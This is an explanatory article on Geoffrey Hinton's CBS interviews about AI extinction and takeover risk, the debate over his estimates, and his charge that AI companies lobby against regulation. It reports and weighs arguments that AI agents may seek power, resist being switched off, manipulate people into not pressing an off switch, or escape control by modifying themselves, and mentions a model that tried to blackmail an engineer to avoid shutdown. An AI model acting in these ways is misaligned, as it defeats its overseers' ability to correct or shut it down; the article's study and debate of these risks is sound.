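# Geoffrey Hinton's CBS interviews on AI extinction, company lobbying and Google's weapons pledge

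## The March 2023 interview and what "not inconceivable" meant

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's chatbots. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". In March 2023 and April 2025, he discussed the future of artificial intelligence with Brook Silva-Braga, a reporter for the American network CBS.

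People remember the first interview for Hinton's answer when Silva-Braga asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton, who still worked for Google, said it was "not inconceivable". He had left Google by the second interview, which people remember mostly for its accusations. CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (2025), reported that he saw a 10 to 20 percent risk of AI eventually taking control from humans, accused the big companies of lobbying for less regulation, and was disappointed by Google's reversal on military AI. CBS (2025) described the two conversations as nearly two years apart, but the gap was a little over two years.

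The two answers concern different outcomes. Silva-Braga's 2023 question was about extinction, the death of all humans, while the 2025 estimate was about takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans, who might or might not survive. Hinton has sometimes linked the two. As Goodyear reported in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, he told the radio programme *As It Happens* that an advanced intelligence could conceivably take over, and that this would mean "the end of people". But a probability of takeover is a probability of extinction only if one assumes that takeover always leads to extinction.

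### Hinton, Google and neural networks

Hinton was still working for Google when CBS interviewed him in March 2023. He had joined in 2013, when the company paid $44 million for a small firm he had founded with two of his graduate students, and had since divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, went on to co-found OpenAI, which made ChatGPT and had become Google's most visible rival.

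A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit affects the next. Training sets these weights automatically. For a chatbot, training begins with showing the network a few words and having it predict the next one. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, explained this to CBS in the same broadcast, and the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) quotes him calling it a "simple technique" with very powerful results.

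The software then compares the guess with the actual next word. It works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. One round changes very little, and the accuracy comes from repeating the process over anything from thousands to trillions of examples, as Understanding AI explains in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The backward calculation is called backpropagation. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised it in a 1986 paper, though they were not the first to think of it.

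Hinton told Silva-Braga that mainstream AI researchers in the 1980s thought it "completely ridiculous" that a big network could start with no innate knowledge and learn to do things from data just by changing its connection strengths. He said the networks of that time disappointed only because the computers were too slow and the datasets too small. The field lacked what is now called compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run or study AI models.

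This history gives Hinton more authority on how neural networks learn than on when they will match people. He had just concluded that his own forecast of when that would happen was much too long.

### The exchange

CBS recorded the interview at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that Hinton co-founded in 2017. The only source for the recording date, March 1, is a Lifeboat Foundation (2023) repost of what appears to be CBS's description of the video. The broadcast date, March 25, is more certain because CBS (2023) lists it. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on March 14. If the recording date is right, Hinton made his forecasts about two weeks before the public could use GPT-4, and viewers heard them eleven days after its release.

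That makes it hard to read the interview as a reaction to GPT-4's launch. Hinton and his interviewer were discussing ChatGPT, which already had more than 100 million users, and he was not especially awed by it. In remarks that Futurism highlighted, he called it "this kind of idiot savant" and said that it did not really understand truth, because it had learned from people who disagree with one another. He expected later systems to handle different worldviews better. Though he worked at Google at the time, he did not want "some big for-profit company deciding what's true".

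Hinton discussed catastrophe in only part of the long interview. He also talked about the history of his field and compared the size of the change under way to "the Industrial Revolution or electricity — or maybe the wheel". The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI* opens with that quote.

The exchange that led to "not inconceivable" began when Silva-Braga said that some people feared AI could take off before anyone was ready, and asked whether that concerned Hinton. "It does a bit," he replied. Until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but now he thought "it may be 20 years or less". Counting from March 2023, the old range ran from 2043 to 2073, and the new one ended in 2043.

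Asked whether it was silly to think general purpose AI could arrive within five years, Hinton said he "wouldn't completely rule that possibility out now", whereas a few years earlier he would have said "no way". He did not say that he expected it by 2028.

Hinton used "general purpose AI" to mean roughly what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with about the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Silva-Braga blurred the two in his next question, which was about the dangers of AGI but described a system "so much smarter than us", which is superintelligence. The University of Toronto's two notices about the broadcast also give different definitions of AGI, one as a machine with human levels of intelligence and the other as AI that far surpasses them. Hinton's "20 years or less"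 applies to general purpose AI. In this exchange he gave no date for superintelligence or for a disaster.

A possible link between the two came up elsewhere in the interview. Silva-Braga asked whether computers were close to having their own ideas for improving themselves. "Yes, we might be," said Hinton. The worry is that a system that improved its own design would then be better at finding the next improvement, so progress would keep speeding up. Silva-Braga said it could "just go fast", and Hinton agreed that this was an issue and that people would have to think hard about control. When Silva-Braga asked whether they could control it, Hinton said, "We don't know. We haven't been there yet, but we can try."

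Asked about the danger, he again said he shared the concern "a bit". He said the aim should be to make AI "synergistic", so that it helps people. He called "the political systems we have" one of the main issues. He had no confidence that President Putin would use AI in ways that help people, and he thought that "if Putin had autonomous lethal weapons he'd use them right away". Such weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The danger in this example comes from what the weapon's owner wants to do with it, and doesn't require a machine that disobeys him.

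Silva-Braga then asked Hinton what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity". He called this the "most pointed version" of the question and told Hinton that he could laugh it off or decline to answer. Hinton said the chances were "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", and laughed. He continued, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

Hinton went on to say, "I think if we're sensible, we'll try and develop it so that it ..." But he worried about "the political system we're in, where it needs everybody to be sensible".

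### What Hinton committed himself to

Hinton's phrase "not inconceivable" gives almost no information about probability. It denies that an event is impossible, which at most rules out a probability of zero. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in a million could sincerely use the phrase, and so could someone who put it at 60 percent. It is therefore a mistake to treat the remark as either a low or a high estimate.

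Hinton's remark was still meaningful. Silva-Braga had given him an easy chance to dismiss the idea of extinction, and a researcher who found it absurd would probably have done so. Hinton made the joke but didn't leave the matter there. He conveyed that he would neither dismiss the possibility nor quantify it. His refusal to dismiss it was worth reporting because he was a scientist of high standing at one of the companies building the technology.

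Nothing in the exchange with Silva-Braga indicates that Hinton was withholding a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction, although "That's all I'll say" invites the suspicion. His position at Google gives it some support. The forum thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the New York Times report of his departure that May, which said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. But being reluctant to criticise an employer is different from hiding an estimate of extinction. One participant in the thread remembered the full interview as "largely dismissive of apocalyptic scenarios" and complimentary about Google's caution. "Largely dismissive" is an overstatement, since Hinton declined to dismiss the worst scenario, but the recollection is some evidence of how mild the conversation could sound to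 a person who had watched it and not just read the quote.

Hinton's condition about being sensible is more informative than the phrase "not inconceivable." He seems to reason that sensible people would try to build AI so that it does not wipe out humanity, but that this works only if everybody is sensible, presumably because one reckless government or company could undo the care of all the others. On this reasoning, the existing political system does not make everybody sensible, so there is a danger even if most developers behave well. Hinton did not explain why everybody has to be sensible or say which political system he meant. He had been talking about Putin moments before, so he most likely meant rivalry among states, though his remark about for-profit companies suggests that he was not thinking only of dictators.

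Hinton's worry was only partly political. He promised only that sensible people would *try*. When Silva-Braga asked whether humans could control self-improving machines, Hinton said that nobody knew. Even with better government, sensible people might still get the engineering wrong. In March 2023 Hinton stressed the political danger more than the technical one, but he left both open.

### What CBS News kept and cut

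Most readers did not see the phrase in this context. On the day of the broadcast, CBS News published a short written version, *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (CBS News, 2023), which reduced the exchange about extinction to one question and a one-line reply. It accurately reported Hinton as saying that it was not inconceivable and that this was all he would say. But it left out his joke about naught and 100 percent, which was the clearest sign that he was refusing to give a number, and his sentence about being sensible. A reader of the story would think Hinton had stopped talking at the point where he went on to explain himself.

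In the written story, the question also became one about the odds of AI "trying to" wipe out humanity. Silva-Braga had asked about AI "just wiping out humanity", which could cover a machine acting on its own, a weapon in human hands, or an accident. "Trying to" implies an intention that neither man had mentioned in the exchange, and it makes the Putin example look like a digression when it was part of the answer.

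CBS News did keep some of the politics. In the next paragraph, it wrote that for Hinton the bigger issue was learning to manage a technology that could give a few companies or governments enormous power. That is a reasonable paraphrase of one of his concerns, but it is about the concentration of power, whereas his answer on extinction was about the need for everyone to behave well at once. The story also kept his advice that people should worry now "even though it's not going to happen in the next year or two", which is useful for preventing panic.

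None of this is misquotation. News stories shorten interviews, this one had a mild headline, and CBS also released the full interview, so anyone could check. But the shortened version kept the words "not inconceivable" and lost much of their context. Futurism put the two words on their own line directly beneath its headline.

In the same story, Frosst gave a dissenting view from industry. He told CBS News that he did not think the technology that companies were then building "naturally leads to artificial general intelligence", and added, "I don't think we're close to that." He was also calm about employment, expecting AI to make many jobs easier and faster. CBS News presented him as one of several people who thought the concern was overblown, and wrote that Hinton "once agreed" but had become more cautious.

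It is hard to tell from two sentences how deeply Frosst and Hinton disagreed. Much depends on what Frosst meant by "naturally". He could be right that systems trained to predict the next word will not grow into AGI by themselves. Hinton, who did not specify a method, could still be right that AGI will arrive within 20 years if researchers add ideas that the systems of 2023 lacked. They did disagree about how near AGI was. Frosst thought it was not close, while Hinton, his former teacher, no longer ruled out five years. Frosst's business may not explain his calm. Cohere sells language models, and alarm might put off customers, but OpenAI sold them too, and CBS News named its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people who were worried.

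## How the remark was received and how it became a number

### First reactions

Within days of the broadcast, people were sharing "not inconceivable" without the rest of Hinton's answer. Futurism ran its account under the words "Nonzero Chance", a fair paraphrase. By June, Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* had cut the exchange even further, to a question about "wiping out humanity" and the reply "That's not inconceivable".

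A user of LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years, had already tried to restore the context. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* gives a transcript of the exchange leading up to the phrase, followed by the user's interpretation. The user thought Hinton seemed more worried about bad actors misusing AI than about well-meaning developers losing control of it. In the user's view, Hinton might or might not put the chance of extinction above 1 percent, or above 10 percent, and perhaps he had a substantial figure in mind but did not want to state it on the record. The user did not think the interview was very strong evidence of what Hinton believed, which was surely right about the number. The reading about bad actors, however, relies heavily on the Putin example and leaves out Hinton's doubts about controlling self-improving machines.

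Some people who watched the whole interview found it reassuring. In the forum thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, one participant called Hinton's view "quite sensible" and contrasted him with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also warns about AI and whom the participant found "a bit unhinged". A month into the thread, a post began with "What a difference a month makes!"

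### Leaving Google

On May 1, Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton had quit his job so he could speak freely about "the dangers of A.I." He was not leaving in protest, and Prakash wrote that he considered Google a "proper steward" of the technology and thought it had acted responsibly.

According to the New York Times interview behind that report, which the forum thread quotes at length, Hinton thought Google had been a proper steward only "until last year". Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Google began racing to release the same kind of product, and Hinton feared that nothing could stop the competition. So although he left Google on friendly terms, he was already making part of the complaint he would make in 2025.

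Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied for the company. He praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs", thanked him for a decade of work, and said Google remained "committed to a responsible approach to A.I." He also pointed out that Google had been among the first companies to publish principles for AI. His statement did not address Hinton's most concrete advice, that companies should not scale these systems up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

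In May Hinton still gave no probability, but he had become much blunter. On May 3 he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us", and added, "I'm not sure there is a solution." On May 30 he signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His view may have hardened since March, so these later statements don't establish that he was understating his worry when he said "not inconceivable".

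His new frankness annoyed some colleagues. In an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, asked why he had not spoken up during his decade of influence there, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. She accused him of skipping over harms already happening, such as discrimination and hate speech, "to worry about something farther off". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, said that talk of AI models setting off an extinction-level event harmed practical policy work. Gomez was disputing the danger itself, while Mitchell was objecting to Hinton's priorities and could be right about those even if he is right about the danger.

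### Marcus finds common ground

Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of neural networks, welcomed Hinton's change of tone in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. He wrote that Hinton had so far been fairly quiet about AI risk, apart from saying "rather cryptically" on CBS that extinction was not inconceivable. Now Hinton was talking about misinformation, misuse and machines that learn unexpected behaviour, and Marcus agreed "with every word". Marcus had just called for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI to work on technical and political solutions. He thought Hinton had reached much the same view, because Hinton's best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling the technology.

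Hinton continued to think that neural networks understand the world, and Marcus continued to think that they do not. After the two exchanged notes, Marcus reported in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on the technical details but agreed that the risks were serious and that independent scientists needed a say. Someone who thinks a chatbot understands nothing can consistently fear what it will do to elections, but it is harder for them to fear that it will seize control, and Hinton and Marcus did not agree about that risk.

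In October 2023, Scott Pelley interviewed Hinton on *60 Minutes*, separately from the two CBS interviews that Silva-Braga conducted. According to CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, Hinton told Pelley that AI systems "do understand", that they might escape control by writing code to modify themselves, and that they could one day take over. "I'm not saying it will happen," he added. Marcus responded with a column in which he inserted his own answers into the transcript, as though he had been a guest on the programme. *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* describes this device and then copies it. Marcus wrote that his main worry was people deliberately misusing AI.

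### LeCun's objections and Hinton's answers

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the fear was "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported his reasons from a press event in Paris that June. LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, but he denied that they would take over, calling that idea "a projection of human nature on machines". He said an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and developers who found a design unsafe could decide not to build it. He compared people worried about AI to someone in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented the turbojet, but engineers later made it extremely reliable.

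Hinton gave his fullest reply to the charge of projection in a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He argued that an AI agent, a system that acts on a task and does not just answer questions, has to be able to set itself subgoals, as a traveller from Switzerland to North America has the subgoal of getting to an airport. In his account, a capable agent will recognise that more power helps with almost any goal, and that it can't finish the job if someone turns it off. Hinton began to call this a self-preservation instinct but corrected himself, saying "It's not an instinct," because the machine would work it out by reasoning.

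This reasoning answers LeCun's point about human nature because it depends only on an agent having goals, not on it having human drives. But it does not establish that an agent will pursue power against its makers' wishes, or that they could not train the tendency away. Hinton's evidence was a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. He did not tell Thompson how often models do such things, or under what conditions.

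Hinton also had an answer to the off switch. At the MIT conference, a few weeks before LeCun spoke in Paris, he said that chatbots would have learned from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" how to manipulate people. He warned that even a system that could not pull a lever itself could "get us to pull levers". Such a system might therefore persuade people not to press an off switch. Hinton had already doubted in March 2023 that people would refrain from building unsafe systems, because he worried that the political system "needs everybody to be sensible".

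LeCun's most interesting argument is his comparison of AI to the turbojet, which depends on whether mistakes will be survivable. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying the ones that failed. Hinton told Pelley that people normally get a totally novel thing wrong the first time, and that "we can't afford to get it wrong with these things". The comparison holds up well if early AI failures are small, but there will be no chance to correct the design if the first serious failure is a takeover, and neither man has shown which will happen.

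### The April 2025 estimate

When Silva-Braga interviewed him again, Hinton said the probability that AI systems get much smarter than people and "just take control away from us" was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". Nolan reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton then narrowed it to "sort of 10% to 20%", remarked that this put him in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk, and called it a "wild guess".

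The wide range commits Hinton to more than the "naught percent and 100 percent" of 2023, because it excludes the view that takeover is too unlikely to worry about. He said that pretty much all the experts could agree on the range, but this is doubtful because LeCun had called the loss of control preposterous, and people do not usually say that about something they think has more than a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

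Hinton backed the narrower figure with a comparison and a question, not a calculation. He compared the situation to keeping a "really cute tiger cub", which should worry you unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. PPC Land also quotes him asking how many examples anyone knows of "less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent things". Hinton thought there were very few when the gap was large.

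The argument about intelligence concerns ability. It suggests that people could not keep control by outwitting a superintelligence, but not that the superintelligence would want control. The tiger comparison concerns motive, and it assumes a good deal, because people know how grown tigers behave but have never seen a fully developed AI. People also choose how to train an AI, whereas a tiger is born with its temperament. Hinton could reply that developers do not yet know how to train in the right motives reliably. That is a strong reason for worry, but it does not support an estimate of 10 to 20 percent over one of 3 or 40 percent.

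Hinton's timeline had also moved, though by less than some coverage suggested. PPC Land presented his "4 to 19 years" until superintelligence as a new forecast and a significant acceleration. The odd endpoints suggest that he had only taken a year off each end of the 5 to 20 years he had been giving since 2023, to account for the time that had passed. PPC Land also compared the range with his March 2023 forecast as if both were about superintelligence, when the earlier one was about general purpose AI.

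Hinton does appear to have revised his forecast in another remark from the 2025 interview. He said there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", which Nolan took to mean AGI and PPC Land took to mean superintelligence. If Nolan is right, Hinton had shortened his estimate from "20 years or less" to "10 years or less" in about two years, moving the outer date from 2043 to 2035.

### Takeover is not extinction

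To get from the chance of takeover to the chance of extinction, one has to multiply by the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Here is an example that uses the middle of Hinton's 2025 range and an assumed value for the missing number:

15% chance of takeover × 50% assumed chance of extinction given takeover = 7.5% chance of extinction through takeover.

If every AI takeover ended in extinction, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be 15 percent, and if one in ten did, it would be 1.5 percent. Other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to build a terrible weapon, would add to that chance.

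Hinton himself has not kept the risk of AI takeover separate from the risk of extinction. In the July 2025 conversation, Thompson asked whether he saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years. "More or less, yes," said Hinton, adding that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". Thompson asked whether the tiger would devour everyone or just a fifth of the audience, and Hinton confirmed a "20% chance it devours all of us". He was now giving extinction within 20 years the probability at the top of his April range for takeover. So Lichtenberg (2026) was not simply misreading Hinton when he gave the figure, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, as a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years.

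### The number in late 2026

The most prominent attack on the estimate came in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026) reports that Huang also called such talk irresponsible and harmful, and said that a claim does not become science because a scientist makes it. The same article describes Hinton's number first as the risk of social collapse and a few paragraphs later as the risk of human extinction, which shows how loosely people now use it.

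Huang was right that the number has no scientific derivation, as Hinton himself had said. Huang's phrase "all of his predictions" is an exaggeration, but Hinton's record as a forecaster is poor. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he later told Thompson he had been wrong by "about a factor of three". In 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His forecast for radiologists was too early and, by his own account, his forecast for AI in general was too late, so his record is a reason to distrust his figure but not to assume that the true one is lower.

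Hinton answered in an October interview with the Guardian, summarised in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. If someone told you that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". This is a good argument for caution under uncertainty, but it depends on the risk being somewhere near 10 percent, since people board buses every day knowing that there is some chance of a crash. Huang's question about where the number comes from therefore still matters.

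A week later, Hinton seemed to give a lower number. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in the headline of an El País interview as saying "I'm not a doomer" and "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". This is consistent with the 10 to 20 percent for takeover if only one takeover in ten or twenty would destroy humanity, but it conflicts with the 20 percent he accepted in July 2025, unless he had changed his mind. The headline may also have shortened his older formula, in which 1 percent was the minimum.

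Hinton's statements in November were grave but contained no new percentage. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that Hinton thought humans might turn out to have been better off without AI, and that he warned of a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. People survive a temporary blackout and can learn from it, so such an incident would fit LeCun's turbojet story as well as Hinton's.

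At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Hinton said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him repeating the argument from 2025, this time comparing the problem to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The other speaker, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, went further and spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his estimate of about 10 percent for the coming year alone, which makes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over several decades look moderate.

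Marcus had moved the other way. In June 2026, after Hinton said that AI companies were creating new "beings", Marcus replied that they were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, and that Hinton "should know better". Hinton compared people who insist that humans are special to those who resisted Copernicus and Darwin. The dispute has less bearing on the risk than their tone suggests, because Hinton's argument about subgoals requires only that a system pursue goals competently, whether or not it has an inner life.

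On November 20, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported Hinton's answer to almost the same question that Silva-Braga had asked in 2023. Asked whether there was really a chance that AI could exterminate mankind, Hinton said, "I think there is a significant chance of that." He again gave no number.

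## The April 2025 charge that AI companies lobby against regulation

In 2023, Hinton had worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". In his second interview with Silva-Braga, which CBS broadcast on April 26, 2025, he said the big companies were failing to be sensible. They were "lobbying to get less AI regulation", he said, although "there's hardly any regulation as it is". CBS News ended the quotation there in its written story, but PPC Land includes the reason he gave in the rest of the sentence, "because they want short-term profits".

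Hinton did not expect the companies to change by themselves. He wanted the public to press governments to "insist that the big companies do serious safety research". He also called on companies to give safety research a large share of their compute, "like a third", and to stop releasing the weights of big models, which anyone can then run and retrain.

Documents can show what the companies lobbied for, but they are weaker evidence of why, because a company that sincerely thinks a bill is bad will write much the same letter as one protecting its profits.

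### The companies' answer to CBS

CBS News asked all the labs mentioned in its story how much of their compute they used for safety research. None gave a number. All said safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, but CBS News found that they "have mostly opposed the regulations lawmakers have put forward so far".

CBS News did not print the replies or list the regulations, so readers cannot check the word "mostly". xAI, one of the labs it named, is an awkward fit because Elon Musk, who ran it, had publicly backed California's SB 1047, the best-known of the proposals, eight months earlier. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever about the future* called Hinton's complaint about profit and safety "hard to verify". It added in the companies' defence that most governments had done a poor job of enforcing any real AI regulation, but that does little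 to excuse the companies if they helped to keep the rules weak.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, describe it honestly and submit to audits. The bill also protected whistleblowers and allowed California's attorney general to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

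Hinton had campaigned for SB 1047. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence and left companies to assess their own risks. They also wrote that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers, an earlier version of Hinton's later remark that there is "hardly any regulation". That remark fits the United States better than the world, because the letter describes SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China.

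According to The Markup (2024), Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta told them it would deter innovation. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter from that June by Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goals but that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

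OpenAI's letter (OpenAI, 2024) is the most useful for testing Hinton's charge because it names legislation the company did support. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that rules for the most advanced models belonged at the federal level and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the country against China. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed, none of which, by his description, would have required the company to do anything. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third funded AI education.

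Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right. Kwon did object to giving state agencies responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but his complaint was about who would enforce the duties, not the duties themselves.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took a different position. It offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and the amended version included many of the changes it requested. That version dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this and still objected to the auditing rules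 and to whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Anthropic therefore lobbied for a weaker bill, which could be seen as watering it down or making it workable, but it did not lobby against having a law at all.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The companies were far from its only opponents, and a person could oppose it for reasons unrelated to short-term profits. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in 2024, took what she called the rare step of writing to the California legislature about the bill. The non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI joined the AI company Hugging Face in asking for changes.

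Hinton and OpenAI agreed in principle that AI rules should be federal, but disagreed about what to do while waiting for Congress. Hinton and his co-signers wrote that strong rules would be federal "in a perfect world", but that Congress was gridlocked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also doubted that Congress would act in time. Those who doubted Congress have the better record so far, since the binding safety rules that American developers of advanced models now face have come from the states.

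### Federal preemption and the state laws

Hinton said the companies wanted less regulation. The best evidence for that is their support for federal preemption, a US federal rule that overrides state laws on AI. Opposition to a new bill is weaker evidence, because it only aims to keep regulation at its current level.

In March 2025, the month before the interview, the companies sent the White House their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, and to set a national framework for advanced models. Meta focused on protecting open models. Anthropic asked for more government involvement, including federal testing of models for national security risks and tighter controls on chip exports.

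OpenAI proposed something close to replacing state rules with a voluntary arrangement, which would reduce regulation. Replacing them with one binding federal rule would not necessarily do so. Hinton's charge therefore fit OpenAI well when he made it. It fit Google fairly well, depending on how demanding the national framework would have been, but did not fit Anthropic.

Federal disclosures show that AI companies' lobbying grew in 2024, but not whether it was against regulation, because the filings list amounts and topics without saying which side a company took. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million lobbying on issues ranging from children's safety to taxes.

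In May 2025, within weeks of the broadcast, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By that report, some of the largest companies were seeking a long suspension of existing laws with no federal standard to replace them, which closely matches Hinton's accusation.

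AI companies, executives and investors then put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

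States kept legislating, and some of the companies came to support the new laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened experts to advise on AI policy, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had pressed California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, but it and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it that September. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, while still asking for a federal law. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

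Hinton sharpened his charge just as it was becoming less accurate. At the end of 2025, soon after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, Hinton gave an interview to CNN. He said that the tech lobby "would rather have no regulations" and seemed to have "got to Trump", The Daily Beast reported. By then, two of the leading developers had supported a state law, though it mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents, and SB 1047 would have required more.

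The companies' case for a single national rule is strongest where state laws conflict, because a developer releases one model for the whole country. It is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are very similar. Hinton and his co-signers also answered the warning that firms would leave California. They argued that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, and that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests.

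Hinton has since taken the argument to Congress. He addressed a briefing on AI for senators at the Capitol on September 16, 2026, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

### Andrew Ng's opposite charge

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, thinks some large AI companies lobby for regulation rather than against it. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that these companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were spreading fear of extinction to win laws that would damage open-source developers. A big company can afford lawyers and audits that a small rival cannot, and a law that makes developers liable for whatever others do with their models hurts developers who give their models away.

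Hinton replied on the social network X that Ng was claiming the idea of extinction was a conspiracy by big tech. He said his own departure from Google did not fit that claim, because he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy, but that exaggerated fears were doing real harm.

Hinton's reply establishes little beyond his own sincerity. Ng's claim was about why companies promote the fear, and they could exploit Hinton's warning even if he gives it honestly. Hinton later made a better reply, though not to Ng. *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Kumar, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he said most companies were *downplaying* the risks. He named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as an exception.

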